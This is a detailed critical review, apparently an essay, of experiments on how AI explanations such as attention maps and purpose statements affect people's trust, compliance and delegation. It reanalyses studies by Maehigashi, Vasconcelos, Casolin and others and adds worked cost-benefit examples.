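In the first set, the average path is .20 higher on the easy task than on the hard one, and also .20 higher for compliance than for reliance. In the second, the gap between tasks is .35 and the gap between compliance and reliance is .05. In the third, the gap between tasks is .05 and the gap between compliance and reliance is .35. A single analysis of all four groups could distinguish the three sets, and it might well support the researchers' conclusions, because both gaps would be significant in the first set.

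Such tests are common in research on AI acceptance. *Generative AI acceptance in study-travel contexts* used a multi-group model to compare primary and middle-school pupils, after checking that its questions measured the same things in both groups. It also re-estimated the model with standard errors that allowed for similarities among pupils from the same school.

There is less evidence that task difficulty changes the effect of maps, and it comes from the kind of comparison the blog post warns about. Under compliance, maps significantly affected trust on the hard task but not on the easy one, with no significant effect in the opposite direction.

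### Difficulty and everything else that changed

Even a significant difference between the tasks would not show that difficulty caused it, because the experiment had only one easy task and one hard one, and they differed in other ways. The easy task used computer-generated bodies and a small network, while the hard one used human faces and a much larger network. The networks also differed in accuracy, and the stated purpose fitted the easy task better. People may also be warier of software that analyses faces than of software that analyses body shape, regardless of difficulty.

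The researchers included the AI's accuracy in each model, which helps to separate the effect of accuracy on trust from the effects of the explanations within a task, but the tasks still differ in other ways. A better test would vary the difficulty within a single task, for example by blurring half of the faces. The researchers could also have used their first experiment, in which people judged every picture, to sort the faces by how many people got them right. They could then have checked whether the purpose statement changed delegation more on the hard faces than on the easy ones. This wouldn't work as well for trust, because participants rated it only once for every ten pictures of mixed difficulty.

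### What the map results mean

The researchers predicted that displaying a map would have no effect on trust, and they count the prediction as supported in three of the four models because the effect was not significant. But a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect. With about 50 people, the standard error of a standardised path is roughly .14, so even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with effects from about −.28 to .28, and an effect at either extreme would matter. By the researchers' standard, a smaller and noisier experiment would have supported the prediction more easily. To support it properly, they would have to choose the smallest effect that matters and show that the plausible range excludes effects that large.

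Where they did find an effect of displaying a map, its size depends on the interpretability score of 0 that they gave people who saw no map. With the earlier invented coefficients, −1.2 for displaying a map and 0.4 for each point of interpretability, a map with a score of 3 has no net effect. If confusing maps average 2.5 and clear ones 3.5, the confusing maps lower trust by 0.2 points and the clear ones raise it by 0.2. Averaged over the two kinds of map, the effect is zero. If the researchers had subtracted 3 from each map's score, the model would have made the same predictions with a display coefficient of zero. Their conclusion that "just displaying" the maps lowered trust therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

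The same coding makes the two map variables nearly duplicate each other. With these average scores and three groups of equal size, their correlation is about .96. This makes their effects hard to separate in a regression, and an estimate that is too low for one coefficient tends to come with one that is too high for the other. In the reported results, every negative path from displaying a map comes with a positive path from interpretability to the same kind of trust. Six of the eight significant paths belong to these pairs, so they are closer to three findings than to six.

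The contrast between clear and confusing maps doesn't depend on the choice of zero, and for compliance it is the most trustworthy of the map results. But the two kinds of map came from different networks, and the researchers adjusted only for how often each network was wrong, not for how obvious its mistakes were. They could have avoided the coding problem by comparing average trust among people who had clear maps, confusing maps and no maps.

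The scores are harder to interpret under reliance because participants saw maps only for the pictures they delegated. The researchers averaged the scores of the maps displayed in each block, so two people in the same version could have different averages just because they delegated different pictures. A participant who delegated nothing in a block saw no maps but was still counted as having them. The researchers don't say what interpretability score they gave that block.

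The check on the maps was also partly circular. The researchers kept the 50 highest-rated clear maps and the 50 lowest-rated confusing ones, then used the same ratings to show that the two sets differed. Selecting maps this way would produce some gap even if they were all equally interpretable and their ratings differed only by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the large gap for faces, but it may account for part of the smaller one for bodies. Having new raters score the selected maps could have shown whether the two sets really differed.

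### Why might trust go with less use?

On the hard task, people with higher cognitive trust used the AI less in the analysis that controlled for emotional trust. The researchers suggest that these people wanted to teach the AI, because the instructions described it as learning from their answers. If they are right, this negative relationship should disappear in a repeat of the experiment without that description.

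It could also arise because the two kinds of trust are so closely related. Suppose the correlation is .8 between cognitive and emotional trust, .25 between cognitive trust and use, and .40 between emotional trust and use. The path from cognitive trust to use is then

(.25 − .8 × .40) / (1 − .8²) ≈ −.19.

In this invented case, people who think the AI is more competent use it more, but the path is negative because it compares people who feel equally secure. A small change in one correlation could also reverse the sign. If the correlation between cognitive trust and use were .35 instead of .25, the path would be about +.08. However, the negative path in the experiment appeared for both reliance and compliance, in separate groups of people, so it is somewhat less likely to be an accident. The simple correlations between cognitive trust and use would show whether people who trusted the AI more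 used it less.

Another possible explanation is that using the AI changed people's trust in it. Participants rated their trust after each set of ten pictures, and the researchers used that rating to explain how often the participants had used the AI on those same ten. If trust is stable, the later rating may be a fair guide to what people felt beforehand. But under reliance, someone who delegates eight pictures sees eight of the AI's answers and may notice several mistakes, while someone who delegates one sees a single answer. Delegating more could therefore lower people's opinion of the AI, even if no one is trying to teach the AI. This can't explain the result for compliance, where everyone saw every answer.

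A model's good fit doesn't help us choose between these explanations. Breckler (1990), in *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology*, complains that researchers rarely mention that a potentially large number of other models would fit exactly as well as their favoured one. The experimenters could at least have measured trust before the use it was meant to explain, by using each trust rating to predict use in the next ten pictures. Each participant would provide four pairs of ratings and later use. This still wouldn't prove that trust affects use, since a cautious person may give low ratings and delegate little throughout.

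### Was more trust desirable?

Maehigashi and colleagues describe an explanation that raises trust as having a positive influence, which refers to the direction of the change but is easy to read as praise. In their first experiment, people were more accurate than the AI on both tasks. Suppose a participant is right on 80% of pictures and the AI on 65%. Each picture she delegates at random is then 15 percentage points less likely to be answered correctly. When the purpose statement lowered trust on the hard task, it may have brought trust closer to the level the AI's accuracy justified, and clear maps may have moved it further away.

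These are averages, so participants might still have done better by delegating the faces they couldn't read to the AI, provided it was more accurate on such faces. People also had only five seconds to look at each picture in the main experiment, which may have reduced their advantage over the AI.

Rates of use aren't enough to determine this either, since people accept many of an AI's answers simply because they already agree with them. But the researchers knew the right answer for every picture, so they could have measured compliance by comparing how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong answers, with and without each explanation. For reliance, they could have checked whether people delegated the pictures on which the AI was more accurate than they were. None of their three predictions was about either comparison.

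## Do other experiments find that task difficulty and type of use matter?

The easy and hard tasks in the 2023 experiment on purpose statements and attention maps differed in more ways than difficulty, but other researchers have varied the difficulty of a single task. Most of their experiments concern compliance, because participants saw the AI's answer before they decided.

### The same team's follow-up

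Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*, asked how much explanation an AI should give. They were concerned that too much would overload people and lead them to trust the AI inappropriately. In one experiment, they measured how different explanations affected people's trust during a classic visual search task. In another, they measured how well people performed a more practical visual identification task.

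In low-complexity tasks, people trusted the AI more and performed better when they saw only its answers. In high-complexity tasks, they did so when the answers came with attention maps that were easy to interpret. *Experimental investigation of XAI design for visual task* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), which appears to describe the same two experiments, adds that performance improved relative to displays with several explanations. So the result for complex tasks doesn't establish that easily interpreted maps were better than no maps.

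The follow-up's result for complex tasks agrees with the team's 2023 finding that more interpretable maps raised trust when people judged the AI's answers on the hard task. In the follow-up, performance also rose. On the easy task, maps had no significant effect in 2023 on the trust of people judging the AI's answers, but people in the follow-up trusted the AI more without explanations. Neither abstract mentions purpose statements or delegation, and the support is weak because neither gives sample sizes or effect sizes.

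### When is an explanation worth checking?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh up, perhaps unconsciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort, so difficulty should matter. This is their explanation for why people often accept wrong answers even when the AI explains them. Some other researchers blame cognitive biases, or the trust that an explanation inspires merely by being there.

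A simplified version of their account shows when an explanation should help. Suppose that a right answer is worth *v* to the nurse at the retina clinic, and that she thinks the software is right with probability *p*. Reading the photograph herself costs her an effort *s*, and using the explanation to check the label costs *e*. Assume that either effort always gets her the right answer. Her three options are then worth

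- *pv* if she accepts the label without thinking,
- *v* − *s* if she reads the photograph herself, and
- *v* − *e* if she checks the label with the explanation.

An explanation stops her from accepting wrong labels only if

*e* < (1 − *p*)*v* < *s*.

The middle term is her average gain from not accepting the AI's advice blindly. If reading the photograph takes less effort than this gain is worth, she will read it with or without an explanation. If checking the explanation takes more effort than the gain is worth, she won't check it.

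Say a right answer is worth 10 and she thinks the software is right 80% of the time, so that the middle term is 2. A sharp photograph costs her 1 to read, so she reads it, and the explanation changes nothing. A blurred one costs 6, so without an explanation she accepts the label. An explanation that costs 1 to check will make her check it, but one that costs 5 won't. (The numbers are invented.)

The nurse's trust in the software affects *p*. If she thinks the software is right 95% of the time, the middle term falls to 0.5, and she no longer checks even the explanation that is easy to check. An explanation that raises her trust without making labels easier to check could therefore lead her to accept more wrong ones.

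Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to explain why earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' reading-comprehension task, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In Buçinca and colleagues' task, people estimated the calories in a photograph of food, and checking the AI's list of ingredients took about as much effort as making the estimate. When the two efforts are nearly equal, people will rarely find the explanation worth checking but the task not worth doing themselves.

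### The maze experiments

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 online participants in total. Each participant had to find the true exit in mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

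The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, which they call overreliance. They tried to keep trust from affecting the results by not telling participants how accurate the AI was and by giving no feedback after a training phase.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 by 10 (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 squares (hard). Half of them saw highlighted paths. The second study added 170 people who got the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which is much harder to check against a maze. In the fourth, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer.

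| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation against highlighted path, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation against highlighted path, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation against highlighted path, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path against highlighted path, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path against highlighted path, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
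| No explanation against highlighted path, hard mazes with bonuses | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Low bonus against high bonus, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

A positive estimate means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named before "against". The estimates are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. They are probably differences in log-odds. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path as with it. For example, if people accepted 20% of wrong suggestions with the path, they would accept about 59% without it.

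Highlighted paths made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions on hard mazes, and the fourth study replicated this. In an exploratory analysis of the first study, people shown highlighted paths also solved more of the hard mazes correctly. So the explanation led people to use the AI more appropriately, not just less. Written paths did no better than no explanation, which fits the idea that people ignore explanations that take too much work.

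The evidence that difficulty changes the effect of explanations is weaker. The researchers conclude that explanations make no difference on easy mazes, but the interval for easy mazes extends to 2.17, so it includes the effect found on hard ones. I roughly estimate from the intervals that the hard and easy effects differ by about 1.6, with a standard error of about 1.1, so the difference could be chance. Without explanations, people did accept far more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones (a difference of 3.97, with an interval from 2.53 to 5.48).

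The results for effort and reward support the account more directly. In the fourth study, the AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes. Someone who always found the right exit would therefore gain about a quarter of a cent per maze from checking with the low bonus, and 12.5 cents with the high one. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the high bonus. In the third study, which was small and exploratory, none of the 15 people who saw paths that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong suggestion.

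### Is a heat map like a path through a maze?

A highlighted path is an unusually good explanation because anyone can follow it and confirm that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. An attention map shows only where the evidence was, which doesn't prove that the label is correct. By the simplified account, checking the label may therefore take almost as much work as reading the photograph, even when the map is effortless to interpret.

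Vasconcelos and colleagues list image classifiers with highlighted regions among the cases where their results may not apply, because the highlights give incomplete information about how the model works. They also deliberately used perfect explanations, which real systems rarely provide.

A purpose statement is the same for every case, so it doesn't make the AI's answers easier to check. It could still affect compliance by changing how accurate people think the AI is or how much they think a right answer matters. The statements in the 2023 experiment mentioned healthcare counselling, so they may have made some participants feel that mistakes were serious, which would have given those participants more reason to check the AI's answers. Nobody has tested this explanation with those statements, but the effect of bonuses on maze-solvers makes it plausible.

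### Difficulty with pictures of birds

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested heat maps on a task closer to the nurse's. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs using a reference picture of each species. They answered, saw an AI's suggestion, and answered again. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs, about the same accuracy as people in pilot studies.

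One group saw only the suggestions. Another also saw a heat map, made with the SHAP method, of the pixels that had contributed to each suggestion. A third saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, and a fourth saw those photographs with heat maps on them. The researchers used Schemmer and colleagues' two scores, relative AI reliance (correcting errors after right advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping right answers after wrong advice).

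| | No explanation | Heat map | Similar photographs | Similar photographs with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy after advice | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Relative AI reliance | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Relative self-reliance | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

None of the explanations improved on the AI's suggestion alone. People who saw similar photographs took more right advice than those who saw only a heat map, but they also took more wrong advice than those who saw no explanation, so they used the AI more but not more appropriately. The two scores add up to 1.30 without an explanation, 1.17 with heat maps, 1.28 with similar photographs and 1.23 with both. Random switching would give 1, so by this rough measure people told good advice from bad at least as well without any explanation.

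The researchers also rated each photograph as simple, if the bird was clear, or complex, if it was blurred, badly lit or otherwise hard to see. They classed participants as more able if their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI, and less able otherwise. Among the less able, accuracy on complex photographs improved most for those who saw similar photographs. Among the more able, accuracy on complex photographs improved for those with no explanation and got worse for everyone else. But none of these differences between explanations was statistically significant, and with 12 photographs and four groups, each split by ability, the experiment could detect only large differences.

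The more able participants were, however, better at deciding when to follow the AI on complex photographs than on simple ones, whatever explanation they saw. Averaged over all four groups, their scores for both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were higher on the complex photographs. Results from a single easy and a single hard task therefore call for caution, because people may use advice differently on a hard task for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

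Casolin and colleagues then tested how well participants understood the AI by asking them to predict its suggestions for four new photographs, which were shown with explanations. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw similar photographs predicted its suggestion correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only heat maps (give or take 21 points). Yet similar photographs had made people worse at rejecting wrong suggestions. A participant may predict that the AI will suggest "sparrow" because both similar photographs show sparrows, and also be convinced by them to answer "sparrow" herself.

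The results of the maze and bird experiments are compatible. In the mazes, explanations made wrong answers obvious, mainly where the answers were otherwise hard to check. With the birds, neither heat maps nor similar photographs showed whether a suggestion was right. Difficulty may therefore increase the benefit of an explanation only when the explanation makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task.

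### More acceptance and better acceptance

*Investigating the Role of Explainability and AI Literacy in User Compliance* (Kühl, Meske and colleagues, 2024) appears to show that explanations raise compliance. Its 562 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, judging five faces alone and then five with an AI's estimate. The control group stopped there. The others judged five more faces with an estimate and an explanation, which was either a chart of the probability the AI assigned to each age or a coloured overlay on the parts of the face that counted for or against its estimate.

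The researchers measured compliance as the distance between a person's guess and the AI's estimate. Guesses were closer to the AI's estimates in the phase with explanations than in the one before, for both the chart (p < .001) and the overlay (p = .013). They were also closer than the control group's guesses.

The design can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. Everyone who saw an explanation had already judged five faces with the AI's help, and may have moved closer to its estimates because they had got used to it. The control group didn't do a third phase, so there is no comparison group with the same practice but no explanation. Giving the control group five more faces without explanations would have provided one.

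Participants also didn't guess each person's age before seeing the AI's estimate, so the measure can't separate people who followed the AI from people who would have given a similar answer anyway. The AI's estimates were wrong by about three years on average, so moving towards them probably made people more accurate. But closeness to the estimates doesn't show whether accuracy improved, or whether people followed good estimates more than bad ones.

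Kühl and colleagues also asked participants about their mental model of the AI, meaning how they pictured its goal, its task and the process it uses. After participants saw the explanations, their scores for the process rose by 0.24 standard deviations with the chart and 0.30 with the overlay. Their scores for the goal hardly changed, which the researchers find unsurprising because the goal of the task had stayed the same. Heat maps and purpose statements may therefore affect different beliefs, but nobody in this experiment saw a purpose statement.

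The researchers also measured participants' AI literacy by asking how skilled they were with AI and how often they used it. In a structural equation model, literacy had a direct effect of −.19 on compliance. It also had a positive indirect effect of about .05 (.271 × .200), because participants with higher literacy had higher mental-model scores (.271), and those with higher scores complied more (.200). The total effect was about −.14, so participants with higher literacy followed the AI somewhat less. The researchers suggest that they were more aware of its imperfections.

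### Can explanations make decisions worse?

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) separated helpful changes of mind from harmful ones. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, both before and after seeing an AI's judgement. They rated the task as fairly difficult (5.78 out of 7). The researchers arranged for the AI to be right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's judgement.

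The researchers counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a harmful change) and from a wrong answer to its right one, then fitted a structural equation model. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent (.192). People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent (.796) and held it more responsible for the outcome (.664). Both beliefs were associated with more harmful changes (.265 for competence and .327 for responsibility). With both beliefs held constant, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful changes (−.255), but its total effect on them was positive (.173).

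Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can make people over-use an AI by making it seem competent and responsible. This mechanism is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. Someone who tends to defer to machines might both call the AI transparent and follow its wrong advice.

The comparison that random assignment does support, between people who saw an explanation and people who didn't, shows a much weaker effect. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful changes was only .105, or about 0.3 extra harmful changes per person over the 12 cars. With 200 people, that could easily be chance (p is about .14). Multiplying the path from explanations to transparency by the total effect of transparency gives an even smaller effect, about .03.

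The results don't clearly show that transparency makes people less discriminating either. Transparency's total effect on helpful changes of mind was .174, nearly identical to its effect on harmful ones. People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. This changes accuracy very little when the AI is right half the time, but it could help when the AI is more accurate.

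In this experiment, people who thought the AI competent accepted more of its wrong answers, whereas on the hard task in the 2023 experiment, people with higher cognitive trust accepted fewer of the AI's answers once emotional trust was taken into account. The models control for different things, so the results need not conflict, but neither supports a general rule about how trust affects compliance.

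### Explanations of one case and explanations of the system

A purpose statement describes the system, whereas an attention map describes one case. Cau and Spano (2025) made a related comparison in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, which reanalysed two earlier experiments where people approved loans (146 participants) or screened job applicants (96 participants). Some participants saw a local explanation of how each feature of an applicant had affected the AI's answer. Others saw a "model-centric" explanation, such as rules or a summary of how the AI behaves. The model-centric explanations described the AI's method rather than its purpose, so the comparison is only a loose parallel.

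When the AI was right, people who saw local explanations were more likely to decide correctly than people who saw the other type (odds ratio 1.46, p = .03). Based on the statistical model's coefficients, local explanations raised accuracy from about 49% to 59% when the AI reported low confidence and from about 73% to 81% when it reported high confidence. So the AI's confidence made more difference than the type of explanation. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment couldn't test whether either type was better than none.

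When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect of local explanations depended on participants' need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The explanations made people with a low need for cognition less likely to accept wrong answers, and people with a high need for cognition more likely to accept them. The analysis used only 133 decisions, and the difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = .041).

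The size of this effect is also uncertain. In the text, Cau and Spano report that acceptance fell from roughly 28% to 11% in the low group and rose from 17% to about 24% in the high group. The coefficients in their results table, which take the hiring task as the baseline, imply a fall from about 81% to 62% and a rise from about 67% to 80%. The changes are in the same direction in both versions, but the table implies much more over-use.

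The maze experiments give this pattern some support. In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the gap between people with and without explanations shrank as need for cognition rose. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking check the answers even without explanations. But the researchers had predicted an effect of need for cognition on hard mazes, and they didn't find one there.

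In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 lung disease cases with a conversational AI. The AI explained its conclusions with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Doctors trusted the AI most when it used highlighted text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy.

Accuracy had little room to change, since it averaged 97.5% with a more reliable version of the AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one. Every condition included some kind of explanation, so the experiment can compare explanation formats but can't measure the effect of having an explanation. Chu and colleagues did not measure how often doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis, so the higher trust ratings are not evidence that highlighted text changed compliance.

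### Choosing before the answer appears

None of these experiments measured delegation, so they can't show whether the same explanation affects delegation and acceptance differently. The evidence for that difference still comes from the 2023 experiment. Komiak and Benbasat studied both types of use with shopping agents, but only asked people what they intended to do.

The fifth maze study comes closest, because participants made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. After some practice, 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with a suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The offer for the maze with an explanation began at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices. The researchers treated the final offer as the point where the participant valued both options equally. If that offer was 60 credits, the explanation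 was worth 40 credits to that participant.

Half of the participants compared explanations on easy and medium mazes, and they valued highlighted paths about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (interval 5 to 29). The other half did only medium mazes, and they valued highlighted paths about 19 credits more than written explanations (interval 10 to 28). On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the second difference was worth about two cents a maze.

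These prices are approximate because the rule that Vasconcelos and colleagues print for changing the offer doesn't always lead to a person's true price. Someone who accepts the explanation at 50 credits and refuses it at 25 should have a price between the two, but the rule makes the next offer 62.5. With only five choices, some participants may have finished far from their true price. This would add noise, though it doesn't obviously favour one kind of maze or explanation.

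The study does show that people can use past experience to judge, before an answer appears, whether an explanation will be worth having. They valued explanations more for harder tasks. Casolin and colleagues cite a related finding that people will wait longer for an AI's advice when a task is harder. In both cases, though, people chose what help to get and still made the final decision themselves, whereas a nurse who delegates a photograph gives up that decision.

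The cost-benefit account can be extended to delegation, although its authors don't do this. Let *r* be the nurse's own accuracy and *q* the accuracy she expects from the software on a photograph like this one. Delegating is worth *qv* to her, and reading the photograph herself is worth *rv* − *s*. She should delegate if

*s* > (*r* − *q*)*v*.

The effort of checking an explanation, *e*, doesn't appear here because she has nothing left to decide about a photograph once she has delegated it. Maps she saw earlier could still affect whether she delegates by changing *q* or *r*, and a purpose statement could do so by changing *q*.

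Difficulty affects both sides of this inequality. Suppose a right answer is again worth 10, and she expects the software to be right on 80% of photographs. On sharp photographs she is right 90% of the time with an effort of 0.5. Since (.9 − .8) × 10 = 1, which is more than 0.5, she reads them herself. On blurred ones she is right 60% of the time with an effort of 6, so she delegates them. Her delegation rate goes from nothing to 100% without any change in her trust or in the explanation. (These numbers are invented too.)

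To test whether difficulty changes how an explanation affects delegation, researchers therefore need to compare people with and without the explanation at each level of difficulty, not just compare delegation rates on easy and hard tasks. They also need tasks on which people delegate some cases but not all. If nearly everyone delegates the hard cases and keeps the easy ones, even an explanation that greatly changes people's trust will hardly change what they delegate.
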